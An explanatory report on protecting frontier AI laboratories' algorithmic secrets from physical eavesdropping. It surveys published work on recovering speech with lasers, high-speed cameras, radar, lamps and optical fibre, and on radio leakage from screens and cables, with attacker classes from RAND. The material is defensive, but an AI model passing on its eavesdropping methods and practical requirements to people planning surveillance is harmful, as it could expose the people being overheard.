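# Emissions security for frontier AI research: how conversations and electronics leak, and how to protect them

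## What is emissions security, and what could a listener learn from an AI laboratory?

Emissions security is the practice of keeping outsiders from reading the sound, vibration, light, radio waves and electrical signals that people and machines give off unintentionally. It began as a way to protect military offices and cipher machines. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable models of their day, now have a similar problem, because much of what makes their models better than competitors' is know-how short enough to say aloud.

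In an imagined conversation in January 2022, two researchers are planning a training run for a language model. One tells the other that their laboratory has been making its models too large and training them on too little text. For a fixed amount of computing, it is better to increase model size and text in equal proportion, with roughly twenty tokens (fragments of words) for each parameter (each of the numbers the model learns). Saying this takes about twenty seconds. The finding is real. DeepMind published it that March, and it changed how the field divides computing between model size and text. A rival who overheard the conversation before publication could have trained a better model on the same chips.

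While the researcher was talking, the voice made the office window vibrate. A screen on the desk showed the plan for the run and cast its light into the room, and the electronics behind the screen gave off faint radio noise that changed with the picture. A listener might be able to recover the same twenty seconds of content from the vibration, the light or the radio noise.

### Emanations, bugs and break-ins

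An emanation is any sound, vibration, light, radio or electrical signal that a person or device gives off unintentionally and that carries information. For example, the whine of a power supply may change with the work the processor is doing, whereas the steady hum of a ventilator carries no useful information. A side channel is a physical by-product of computing, such as power draw or radio noise, that reveals what a machine is computing. TEMPEST is the US and NATO code name for reading information from equipment's emanations, and also for the standards that prevent it. Official usage tends to limit "emissions security" to equipment, but for an AI laboratory it makes sense to include speech, since the same window can leak both a voice and the contents of a screen.

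Bugging and hacking are different from collecting emissions. To plant a bug, a spy has to get a microphone or transmitter into the room. A hacker takes over a phone, laptop or conference system that is already there and uses its microphone or copies its files. Both leave something for the owner to find, such as a device in the ceiling or a program on the laptop. A person who records the vibration of a window from across the street leaves nothing behind, so neither a search nor a software update will help. The owner can only weaken the signal, mask it with noise or keep the listener further away.

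An attack can combine hacking with eavesdropping. Malicious software can make a computer that has no network connection send out ultrasound, or radio noise from one of its own data cables, for a nearby receiver to pick up.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is the fullest catalogue of ways to steal an AI company's methods. It describes 44 ways and lists these techniques separately. Most of the 44 come from an earlier RAND list of ways to steal trained models. Six are new, and three of those involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance by devices hidden inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. Side-channel attacks were already on the earlier list, but the report rates them as more practical against methods than against models because methods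 are much smaller. The experts RAND consulted worried more about leaks through people, by bribery, careless talk or a change of employer, than about any emission.

### Measuring a leak in decibels

Almost all measurements of leakage, and of protection against it, are given in decibels (dB), which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. For sound pressure or radio field strength, the number of decibels is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 20 dB is a factor of 10, 40 dB a factor of 100 and 60 dB a factor of 1,000. Power is proportional to the square of pressure or field strength, so 20 dB is a factor of 100 in power.

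A person talking normally produces about 60 dB at a distance of one metre, relative to the faintest sound a healthy ear can detect. If a wall reduces the voice by 40 dB, it cuts the sound pressure to a hundredth, and roughly 20 dB remain on the far side. That is quieter than the background noise in nearly any office, so someone in the next room would hear nothing. A sensitive instrument pressed to the wall might still pick up more than an ear can. Judging whether a conversation is safe therefore requires knowing how much sound the wall blocks, how noisy the far side is, and having some idea of the listener's equipment.

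Multiplying ratios corresponds to adding decibels, so two barriers that each reduce a signal's amplitude by a factor of ten (20 dB) together reduce it by a factor of 100 (40 dB). Distance also reduces the signal. In open air, the sound from a small source drops by about 20 dB when the listener moves ten times further away.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

RAND calls the thing at risk "algorithmic insight"; others call it an algorithmic secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define it as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system by making it more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes chips, raw data, finished models and anything already public, such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters.

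The report sorts insights by the stage at which they apply. Training insights cover how to design the network, train it, choose and clean its data, and divide a computing budget. The remark in the imagined office is one example, and the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is another. Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer the model's later behaviour. Inference insights make a finished model run faster, more cheaply or better. For instance, quantization stores the model's parameters with fewer digits, and speculative decoding lets a small model draft text that a large one checks.

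These categories overlap. The report lists distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, under both training and inference, and it lists prompting a model to reason step by step under both post-training and inference. The overlap matters little to a security officer, because the stage at which a method applies is almost no guide to how easily it leaks. Six other properties are better guides, and the 2022 finding illustrates each of them.

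Size comes first for a listener. The finding fits in a sentence, whereas a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too long to read out in a meeting. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their work. Everyone who plans a training run needs a rule for dividing the budget, and any of them may discuss it in a room with a window. Medium is the form the insight takes. This one would exist at once in speech, on a slide, on a whiteboard, in a configuration file and in people's memories, and each form leaks in its own way. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product alone. Anyone who learned a new model's size and the amount of text it was trained on could have worked out the ratio, while a trick that stabilises training may leave no trace in the finished model.

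The remaining two properties affect an insight's value to a thief. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models and hardware, and a rule about budgets carries over almost anywhere. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable, which depends on when something better replaces it and when someone else finds it independently. DeepMind ended the shelf life of its 2022 finding by publishing it.

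RAND's report finds no strong correlation between how valuable a method is and how much information is needed to convey it, so the most valuable methods are not necessarily the hardest to steal. According to participants in RAND's workshop, the transformer is compact enough that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could have given it away.

### Methods against model weights

Public discussion of AI theft has mostly concerned model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024) studied weights because they concentrate all the computing, data and algorithms that went into a model, and because a company has a fair chance of defending them. They form one very large file, up to terabytes for frontier models, and most uses do not require anyone to read the whole file freely, so a company can keep it on a few servers behind interfaces that resist copying. RAND set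 aside a model's architecture as harder to secure because it is far smaller, many more researchers and engineers need to know it, and it can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer."

A thief who steals the weights can run the model at once, while one who steals a method has no model to run but can apply the method to every model they train from then on.

For emissions, the size of the information makes the largest difference. Suppose a leak carries 1,000 bits a second. A 2-terabyte file is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits and would take about 500 years to leak. A 3,000-character written summary of a method, at eight bits a character, is 24,000 bits and would take 24 seconds.

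| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key of 256 bits | 256 | a quarter of a second |
| Summary of a method, 3,000 characters | 24,000 | 24 seconds |
| Training pipeline, 50,000 lines of 40 characters | 16 million | about 4.5 hours |
| Model weights, 2 terabytes | 16 trillion | about 500 years |

The exact rate hardly matters to the comparison, because a leak ten times faster would still need fifty years for the weights. To take them within a year, the eavesdropper would need about half a million bits a second without interruption, and the whole file would have to pass through the leaking equipment in that time. Speech is slower than the round number. At 150 words a minute, those 3,000 characters take more than three minutes to say, which is about 120 bits of plain text a second. That is fast enough when the secret is a summary, and listeners can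 miss a fair number of words and still follow the meaning.

But this calculation leaves out a good deal, most importantly the short secrets in the top row of the table. A password or key that leaks in under a second may let a hacker copy the weights over an ordinary network connection, at network speed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify keys and credentials as the most likely target of a side-channel attack. So although the five-hundred-year figure is a reason not to fear direct theft of the weights through emissions, emissions from the machines and keyboards that handle passwords remain a concern.

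### What a recipient needs

The calculation also assumes that a method is immediately valuable to whoever receives it, but using a training recipe takes chips, data and engineers. RAND's report makes this point and adds that a thief without them could still sell the recipe to someone better equipped.

Many algorithmic innovations also barely help, or even do harm, in small training runs and become useful only in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If that pattern holds, the eavesdropper with the most to gain is another well-equipped laboratory, or a state that can supply one.

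Such a recipient can gain more than the method itself, because learning which idea worked lets them skip the trials of those that failed. Researchers make progress by trying ideas, and each trial uses computing. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experimental computing to the power 0.45. The exponents are a modelling choice, but they give experimental computing nearly as much weight as labour. An overheard complaint that an approach took two months and failed is also useful, because the listener can avoid repeating the work. RAND's report counts as an insight any know-how that could meaningfully speed up a third party's progress, which would include a record of failed approaches. However, its definition refers to techniques that improve systems, which seems to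 exclude failures.

### What better methods are worth

The usual way to value algorithmic progress is by how much the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time. According to RAND's report, this amount halved about every eight months for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold gain each year.

A later estimate is higher and much less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They assumed that capability is *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computing used in training, *k* is how much capability rises per unit of log *F*, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. Within a family of models that share a recipe, only *F* changes, so they could estimate *k* from the family's scores. The average *k* for three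 families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

The estimate of six has a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which is estimated from three families of four models each. Two families imply a yearly factor of 4 or 5. The third implies 20, a result that Ho and colleagues distrust but have found no reason to discard. The yearly rise in *b* is also uncertain. Even with *k* taken from the first Llama family alone, the 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from 2 to 10. Because *b* covers the whole recipe, the gain includes better data as well as better algorithms in the narrow sense.

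More recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published a record of how the company's models have improved at predicting text and commented that "labs rarely share this kind of data." Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms but called computing an important foundation still, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish conceded that disclosing the figure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.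 Laboratories normally keep secret the single number that measures how much computing went into a model.

A laboratory's redactions to other people's publications also indicate what it thinks a rival could use. METR is an outside evaluator that had unusual access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that its redactions aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions show that Anthropic believes a competitor could learn a good deal from words alone, though they do not prove that each item was valuable, because a company has commercial reasons to redact broadly.

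These rates describe the progress of the whole frontier, including everything that laboratories publish, so a single overheard conversation would be worth less than they suggest. As a rough upper limit, if an eavesdropper collected all the progress of the past six months and none of it was public, the gain would be equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much computing power at a threefold yearly rate, or 2.4 times at a sixfold rate. For a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, even a small fraction of that gain would be worth a large sum. It would also lose its value quickly, because the leading developers are close together. Ho and colleagues estimate that in late 2025 the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier was rising 0.55 units a year, which probably put the leading developers some months apart.

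Better methods don't remove the need for hardware either. RAND's report cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a case of algorithms making up for scarce chips. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, and the company put the computing cost of its final training run at $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

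### Who might be listening

How much protection a laboratory needs depends on who might attack it. RAND classifies attackers by operational capacity, on a scale from OC1 to OC5. It developed the scale for the theft of model weights and later applied it to the theft of insights. Each level describes the effort behind a single operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
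| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days | up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer means but real access | up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
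| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold at the other two steps. OC3 also includes both employees with a grievance and criminal syndicates, which have little in common except that defending against either costs about the same.

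For emissions security, the important step is the one to OC4. The definitions of the lower levels describe people skilled in information security. OC4 adds specialists in physical operations and in recruiting human sources, along with legal cover from a state. These people can rent a room, park a van or sit undisturbed near a building for months. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a laboratory can face one without being any state's highest priority.

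The lower levels fit less well because RAND built the scale around hacking. An OC1 attacker is an amateur at breaking into computers. The definition doesn't cover someone with $1,000 and a good knowledge of acoustics or radio, who might get further by targeting an uncurtained window than a well-maintained server. RAND pairs each capacity with an insight security level of the same number, ISL1 to ISL5, meant to stop attackers of that capacity.

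## How can speech be recovered from outside a room?

Speech makes objects in a room vibrate, including window panes, paper cups, lamps and foil lids. Even if the window is shut and hardly any sound reaches the street, an outsider who can measure one of these vibrations finely enough can recover the speech without entering the room. Researchers have done this with lasers, cameras, radar and telephone companies' optical cables. How well it works depends heavily on how loud the sound is and which object it shakes. Most of the published successes used a loudspeaker, often a loud one, whereas a real eavesdropper would often be listening to a person talking.

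### How a laser microphone works

A voice is a rapid alternation of slightly higher and slightly lower air pressure. When it reaches a window, it makes the pane vibrate in the same pattern, hundreds or thousands of times a second. An eavesdropper shines a laser at the pane, perhaps an invisible infrared one, and catches the reflection. In the simplest designs, the vibrating glass tilts the reflected beam slightly, so that more or less of it lands on a light detector. The detector's current then rises and falls with the voice, and an amplifier and headphones turn it back into sound.

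Laboratory instruments called laser vibrometers measure the motion of the glass directly. Because of the Doppler effect, light reflected from a surface returns at a slightly higher frequency when the surface is moving towards the instrument and a slightly lower one when it is moving away. The vibrometer mixes the returning light with some of the original beam, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the surface's speed from moment to moment. Played as audio, these measurements contain the voice and everything else that shook the glass.

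The motion is extremely small. Speech at 60 dB has a pressure of about 0.02 pascal, against roughly 100,000 pascals for the atmosphere itself. At a hard surface the pressure about doubles, because the reflected sound adds to the arriving sound. Over much of the range of speech, the pane resists mainly by its inertia, so its speed is about

*v* = 2*p* / (*ωm*),

where *p* is the sound pressure, *m* is the mass of a square metre of glass and *ω* is 2π times the frequency. Dividing by *ω* once more gives the distance the pane moves, 2*p* / (*ω*²*m*). Glass 6 mm thick weighs 15 kilograms per square metre. At 500 Hz, *ω* is about 3,140 per second, and the pane moves 0.04 / (3,140² × 15) metres, or about 0.3 nanometres. That is roughly the width of an atom.

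Higher frequencies move the pane even less. At 2,000 Hz the same pressure produces a quarter of the speed and a sixteenth of the distance. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the consonants that matter most for understanding English, such as k, p, s and t, lie around 2,000 Hz. An eavesdropper can therefore recover a voice's pitch and vowels from a window more easily than its words.

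The best vibrometers can resolve about a thousandth of that 0.3-nanometre movement, so its small size alone does not protect the room. The practical difficulties for an eavesdropper are the path of the light and other vibrations in the glass. *Laser Beam Eavesdropping* (Murray, 2019) describes tests by a security consultancy that built its own laser system in 1988. The system recovered very good audio under controlled conditions, but Murray says the reflection is very hard to catch outside them.

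Flat glass reflects like a mirror, so the beam returns to its source only if it hits the pane at a right angle. If the pane is one degree off, the reflection leaves two degrees off and misses the source by about 3.5 metres over a distance of 100 metres. The eavesdropper then has to put the detector where the reflection lands, which may be in mid-air or in someone else's office. Steeper angles also distorted the sound in Murray's tests. Longer range makes aiming harder and exposes more of the beam to moving air, dust and rain. Wind blowing through the beam produced a noise that Murray compares to aircraft engines.

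Traffic vibrates the window along with the conversation. At the same frequency, street noise of 70 dB moves the glass about three times as far as a voice of 60 dB. Murray found that filtering helped only marginally once the noise outside was as loud as the talk inside. Double glazing weakens the signal further, since the inner pane has to move the outer one through a layer of air, and each of its four surfaces reflects the beam separately. An eavesdropper can avoid some of the street noise by aiming through the window at an object in the room, but the beam loses power at every pane on the way in and out.

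The idea of recovering speech from reflected light is older than the laser. In 1880 Alexander Graham Bell and Sumner Tainter sent speech 213 metres on a beam of reflected light, for communication rather than eavesdropping. Popular histories usually credit Lev Theremin, inventor of the theremin, with a 1940s Soviet system that used infrared light to pick up speech from windows. The attribution is plausible but hard to confirm. *Laser Meager Listener* (Walker and Saxena, 2022) dates the idea to 1940 and names no inventor.

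At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, the security researcher Samy Kamkar demonstrated a more recent variant, which uses a laser to pick up keystrokes through a window and work out what the person is typing. Different keys make slightly different sounds, so an eavesdropper can tell them apart without understanding any speech. The main risk is to passwords. The summary of Kamkar's talk, *Optical Espionage* (2024), gives neither a range nor an error rate, so the demonstration is good evidence that the method can work, but not of how often it would.

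### What a $47,000 laser heard

Walker and Saxena tested how much speech someone could recover with a laser that anyone can buy. They used two laser vibrometers from the German company Polytec, which cost about $28,000 and $47,000 with their software. The more expensive one can detect a movement of 0.3 picometres.

Nearly all the test conditions favoured the eavesdropper. The laser was about three metres from its target and hit it at a right angle. The room was quiet, and only one voice spoke at a time, from half a metre away. The targets were paper, plastic and foam cups of water, some of them behind glass, and a double-pane window installed within the past year. The speech came from a man reading ten standard test sentences or a loudspeaker playing recordings of such sentences. "Normal" loudness meant 40 to 60 dB and "loud" meant above 70 dB. In some trials the loudspeaker was on the same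 table as the cup, so vibration could travel through the wood, while in others it stood apart and the sound had to travel through the air.

Walker and Saxena then cleaned the recordings with standard noise-reduction software and played the best ones to 97 native English speakers, who could replay each as often as they liked.

| Target and source of sound | Words right, average listener | Words right, best listener |
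|---|---|---|
| Foam cup, loud loudspeaker on the same table | 18% | 65% |
| Foam cup, loudspeaker at normal level, through air | 1.6% | 7% |
| Foam cup, person speaking normally | 0.6% | 5% |
| Paper or plastic cup, person speaking normally | 0% | 0% |
| Window, loud loudspeaker | 0.08% | 4% |
| Window, loudspeaker at normal level | 0% | 0% |

Where both instruments made the same measurement, the row gives the better result. In the favourable cases, Google's speech recogniser did worse than the people, and it never recognised more than 17% of the words.

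A live voice at normal loudness showed no significant leakage, but for the window this evidence is weaker than the table might suggest. Walker and Saxena recorded live speech from the window with the cheaper vibrometer and found no meaningful mathematical match with the original, but they did not play those recordings to listeners. When the loudspeaker played loudly behind the window, 83% of listeners' answers about whether the speaker was a man or a woman were correct, even though almost nobody could make out a word. This makes physical sense because a pane keeps the low frequencies that carry pitch.

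These results are good evidence against the cheap "laser spy" kits sold online, but weaker evidence about what a state could do. Walker and Saxena explicitly leave intelligence agencies out of their study, and they cite a long-range laser listening device from a vendor called Argo-A Security that reportedly picks up speech through a window from 500 metres and is sold only to governments and police. That figure is given without the word accuracy, type of glass or loudness of the speech. A stronger laser, larger optics, a thin single pane and a raised voice would all help the eavesdropper, so a skilled team may well get far better results than those in the table. But even an excellent instrument can't remove traffic noise that is already in the glass's vibrations.

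The noise-reduction software was also generic, and neither it nor Google's recogniser had been trained on laser recordings. More recent work with radar suggests that training a recogniser for a specific sensor can make a large difference, so some of those zero scores might now rise slightly, though probably not enough to produce transcripts.

One method does not need a mirror-like reflection. When a laser strikes a rough surface, the scattered light forms a grainy pattern called speckle, and a deliberately defocused camera records the grains shifting as the surface tilts. Researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel and the University of Valencia published sound samples recovered this way, including one from a mobile phone at 60 metres and others from a person's neck and face at 30 and 100 metres. Murray, who listened to the samples, suspects that somebody swapped the labels on the last two.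 *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum* (2026) describes speckle as far more sensitive to small vibrations than ordinary video, and uses it to measure many points on a surface at once and estimate the sound that moved them.

### High-speed video and hanging lamps

A camera can recover sound using ordinary light if it films an object that moves more than a window does. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) filmed everyday objects, such as a potted plant, a glass of water and a bag of crisps, with a high-speed camera and partly recovered the sound around them. The objects move by much less than one pixel, so the software detects the movement by combining slight changes in brightness across many pixels. In one experiment, they recovered intelligible speech from a crisp bag about 4.6 metres away behind soundproof glass, according to Tech Briefs' *Researchers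 Extract Audio from Visual Information*.

The bag made the sound much easier to recover because it moved by tenths of a micrometre while a recording of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" played (Scoles, 2014, *World's First 'Visual Microphone' Extracts Sound From Movement*). It moved several hundred times as far as the office pane, which moved 0.3 nanometres, partly because a bag weighs so little and perhaps partly because the sound was louder.

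The camera also has to take pictures fast enough. A recording can capture frequencies only up to half its frame rate. In some experiments, Davis and colleagues filmed at 2,000 to 6,000 frames a second, which captures frequencies up to 1,000 to 3,000 Hz. A normal camera at 60 frames a second would reach only 30 Hz, below any voice, although they also recovered some sound with consumer cameras that expose the picture one row at a time. Later researchers have replaced the high-speed camera with a pair of slower ones or with sensors that record only changes in brightness. All of these methods still need light and a clear view of a flimsy object.

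A method called Lamphone recovers speech from a lamp's own light, which a sensor measures through a window. Sound makes the bulb swing slightly, and since a bulb doesn't shine equally in all directions, the light reaching the sensor varies with the swing. Han and colleagues give the range as up to 35 metres, the longest of any method here with a published test using a room object and no laser. Walker and Saxena object that the Lamphone experiment they examined used only loud speech from a loudspeaker. A laboratory can therefore infer little from that range about the risk to two people talking quietly under a lamp.

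### Directional microphones

A directional microphone picks up speech directly from the air, so it needs no vibrating object. A dish or a long tube is more sensitive to sound from one direction, which raises a voice relative to noise from elsewhere, perhaps by 10 or 15 dB for a portable one. In open air, a voice of 60 dB at one metre falls to 40 dB at ten metres and 20 dB at a hundred. On a street with 60 dB of noise, a voice a hundred metres away is 40 dB quieter than the noise, and the microphone makes up less than half of that difference. It could work well at ten metres in a quiet park. A closed window reduces the voice by perhaps another 30 dB, so conversations are exposed mainly near open windows, on roof terraces and on the walk to lunch.

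*SuperEar* (2025), a paper on eavesdropping on mobile calls, points out that optical and radar methods usually depend on a fixed surface, and that an eavesdropper outdoors has trouble keeping a beam on a moving target. Talking on a walk outside therefore makes speech harder to recover with a laser, but may make it easier to pick up with a microphone.

### Millimetre-wave radar

Radar of the kind fitted to cars uses radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through glass, cardboard and many other materials that contain no metal. The radar measures the phase of the echo, meaning the point that the wave has reached in its cycle. If the target moves by a distance *d*, the phase changes by 4π*d*/*λ*, where *λ* is the wavelength. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, about 6,000 times that of red laser light, so the same movement produces a phase change about 6,000 times smaller. A car radar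 therefore cannot detect a window pane moving by the width of an atom. It has to measure something behind the pane that moves more, such as a loudspeaker, a phone's earpiece or a sheet of foil.

In *Wireless-Tap*, Basak and Gowda (2025) aimed a commercial radar at the earpieces of smartphones during calls and transcribed the remote caller's speech with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, they got 59% of the words right at 50 centimetres and 2% at three metres. An earlier version, described in *mmWave-Whisper* (Basak, Padarthi and Gowda, 2024), got 45% right at distances of 25 to 125 centimetres. Press reports tended to pair the best accuracy with the longest distance, which made the method sound much more alarming than it is. An eavesdropper close enough to get the good results could often hear the phone user's half of the call by ear.

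Conference calls are more promising, because the remote voices come out of a loudspeaker. Han and colleagues played 2,400 sentences from audiobooks at 75 dB, half a metre from a plastic film with a thin metal coating, and put the radar a metre and a half from the film. An unadapted recogniser got about 70% of the words wrong. After they retrained part of it on their own reconstructed audio, the word error rate fell to 34%, against 7% for the original recordings. (The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words actually spoken.)

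In Han and colleagues' other tests, sound quality held at distances up to three metres and fell slightly at 4.5 metres, but it dropped sharply when the radar viewed the film from 45 degrees. Glass between the radar and the film noticeably degraded the sound, but speech remained intelligible. Turning the loudspeaker down to 65 dB did little harm, but at 55 dB, which is nearer to quiet conversation, distortion exceeded their limit for good speech. Their scenario also assumes that suitable film is already in the room. Crisp bags and coffee pouches contain similar material, but an eavesdropper who has to put the film there is doing something close to planting a bug.

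Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied in-person meetings in *Who Speaks What from Afar*. They placed a radar outside a soundproof room with a double-pane window and measured the vibrations of three sheets of tinfoil on the table inside. A voice shakes the three sheets in slightly different proportions depending on the speaker's seat, so software can tell speakers apart by position without knowing their voices. It told three live volunteers apart with 99% accuracy, and in tests with a loudspeaker moved between positions, accuracy still exceeded 90% when the foil was 2.8 metres from the radar. Recovering the words was harder, and they got 85% accuracy on spoken digits from zero to nine played through a loudspeaker. With live voices, they measured who was speaking and the quality of the signal, but did not try to transcribe free conversation.

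The first public competition in this field produced less impressive results. Tan, Reju and colleagues (2026), in *ICASSP 2026 Radar Acoustic Speech Enhancement (RASE) Challenge*, recorded speech through glass from a loudspeaker's surface and from aluminium foil beside it, and asked teams to restore it. The winning entry, from Wuhan University, scored 0.25 on an intelligibility measure where 1 means a match with clean speech. The second-placed entry scored 0.26 but lost on other measures. Han and colleagues had reported 0.80, but on an older, more lenient measure of the same family, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

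Still, part of the gap is probably real. Tan and colleagues tested on speech from a collection the teams had never seen, whereas Han and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection, film and room. The competition also forbade outside data and pretrained models, which an eavesdropper would use, so its scores probably understate what a determined group could achieve. *RadarVox* (2026) concludes that radar alone can't reconstruct speech with high fidelity and works better as an aid to a microphone.

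VibSpeech combines radar with a short sample of the target's voice, and Han and colleagues report that its results get much worse without the sample. Samples of well-known researchers are easy to find because they have given recorded talks. Headphones are a weaker defence than they seem, since *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of the field, lists radar systems that pick up the vibration of over-ear headphones.

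### Optical fibre

Most modern offices have at least one optical fibre running into them, and some have several that nobody uses. Fibre has a reputation for security because it gives off no radio noise, but sound stretches the glass very slightly. A technique called distributed acoustic sensing sends laser pulses into one end of a fibre and measures the faint light that scatters back from every point along it. Stretching the fibre shifts the phase of the scattered light, and the time the light takes to return shows where the stretch happened. Geologists use this technique to detect earthquakes with fibre cables.

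In *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) taped four metres of standard optical fibre along a skirting board and played sound at 80 dB from a metre away. They recovered nothing intelligible, although footsteps showed up clearly. They then wound fibre around a light hollow cylinder, small enough to hide in the box where installers leave spare cable. Sound makes the cylinder swell and shrink, and each turn of fibre adds to the total stretch. With this device they recovered more than 80% of the information in speech from up to two metres away. Ultrasonic jammers, which disable ordinary microphones, had little effect on it.

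This requires someone to install the coil in the room and also reach the other end of the cable, so the eavesdropper needs a corrupt technician's help or a convincing disguise. Slack cable that is already coiled might partly serve the same purpose. In *Privacy Concerns of DAS*, Smith, Lythgoe and colleagues (2026) recovered speech from fibre already in use for a geophysical survey, and found that coiled fibre picked up speech better than straight fibre. They note that telephone companies leave such coils throughout their networks.

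The best result, automatic transcription, worked only with coiled cable lying exposed on the surface, no more than five metres from the loudspeaker, according to a *Science* article quoted in Slashdot's *Fiber Optic Cables Can Eavesdrop On Nearby Conversations*. Straight cable picked up sound poorly across the experiments, but a loop of spare cable in the meeting room is worth checking.

### Known words and technical talk

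Recognising spoken digits with 85% accuracy is a much easier task than transcribing free sentences with a 34% error rate. Software that recognises digits only has to tell ten patterns apart, and a random guess is right one time in ten. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, many words differ by a single consonant, and consonants are the part of speech that vibrating objects preserve worst. An eavesdropper could use digit recognition to steal a numerical code read aloud, but not to follow an argument about how to train a model.

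Suppose an eavesdropper gets each word right 66% of the time and errors are independent. The chance of getting all five words of "twenty tokens for each parameter" is 0.66⁵, or about one in eight. The chance of getting the three key words, "twenty", "tokens" and "parameter", is 29%. If the researchers repeat the phrase five times in a meeting, the chance of getting the whole phrase at least once rises to about a half. In practice, repetition helps less than this, because a word that the sensor captures badly once will probably come out badly again. Numbers are also hard to infer from context, and a rule for dividing a computing budget is of little use without its number.

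How much speech a listener can recover also depends on their knowledge of the subject. *A Fly on the Wall* (2024) describes how speech leaks through the sensors that monitor air pressure in buildings such as semiconductor plants. Eighteen volunteers who listened to recovered everyday sentences had an average word error rate of 35%. They did worse on sentences about chip manufacturing because they did not know the vocabulary. An engineer from a competing laboratory would understand more of the same recording than a hired listener, since someone who expects to hear about learning rates and batch sizes can recognise those terms from fragments.

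Speech-recognition models come already trained on large amounts of ordinary speech, so an eavesdropper only has to adapt them to a poor sensor. Both Basak and Gowda, and Han and colleagues, did this partly with synthetic data, which they made by distorting clean public recordings until they resembled the radar's output. Neither group needed recordings of the victim. In the 2022 laser experiments, the best human listener recognised 65% of the words in the easiest case, while Google's recogniser got 10%. Three years later, an adapted recogniser reached a 34% error rate on unrestricted sentences, though with a different sensor and a piece of film well suited to the task. Software can also search months of recordings for the few minutes that matter, which no team of listeners would have the patience to do.

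A speech recognition model cannot recover a consonant that never rose above the noise, so it fills the gap with whatever is likely. This helps with ordinary conversation but can mislead with new research, where the valuable word is often an unlikely one. If the model picks up only half of an unfamiliar term, it may well substitute a familiar one and still produce a fluent sentence, leaving the eavesdropper no easy way to spot the error. At the error rates published so far, someone outside the room would probably learn which problem the two researchers were working on well before learning how they had solved it.

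## How do screens, keyboards and microphones leak by radio?

Screens, keyboards and microphones give off faint radio noise that passes through curtains and most interior walls. This noise can reveal the plan on a screen, a password as it is typed and, if a laptop's microphone is on, the conversation in the room, whereas a window pane can leak only what people say aloud. In one test with a laptop's flat screen, the text was easy to read from ten metres away with two offices in between. Most newer experiments put the antenna much closer, from under a centimetre to about five metres away.

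### Why wires radiate

When the current in a wire changes, the magnetic field around the wire changes too, and part of that change travels away as a radio wave. A steady current produces a steady field, which does not radiate. Digital circuits represent data as voltages that switch between two levels, so each change from 0 to 1 or back pushes a brief pulse of current along a wire. Alternating bits cause many pulses and a run of identical bits causes hardly any, so the radio noise varies with the data.

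A wire radiates efficiently if it is at least about a quarter of a wavelength long, which is 25 centimetres at 300 MHz. The connections inside a chip are far too short, but a monitor lead, a mains cable or the cable through a laptop's hinge is about the right size. Digital pulses contain less energy at higher frequencies, but the circuits radiate better there. According to *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (van Eck, 1985), these two effects can offset each other, and the noise may then stay equally strong up to several hundred megahertz.

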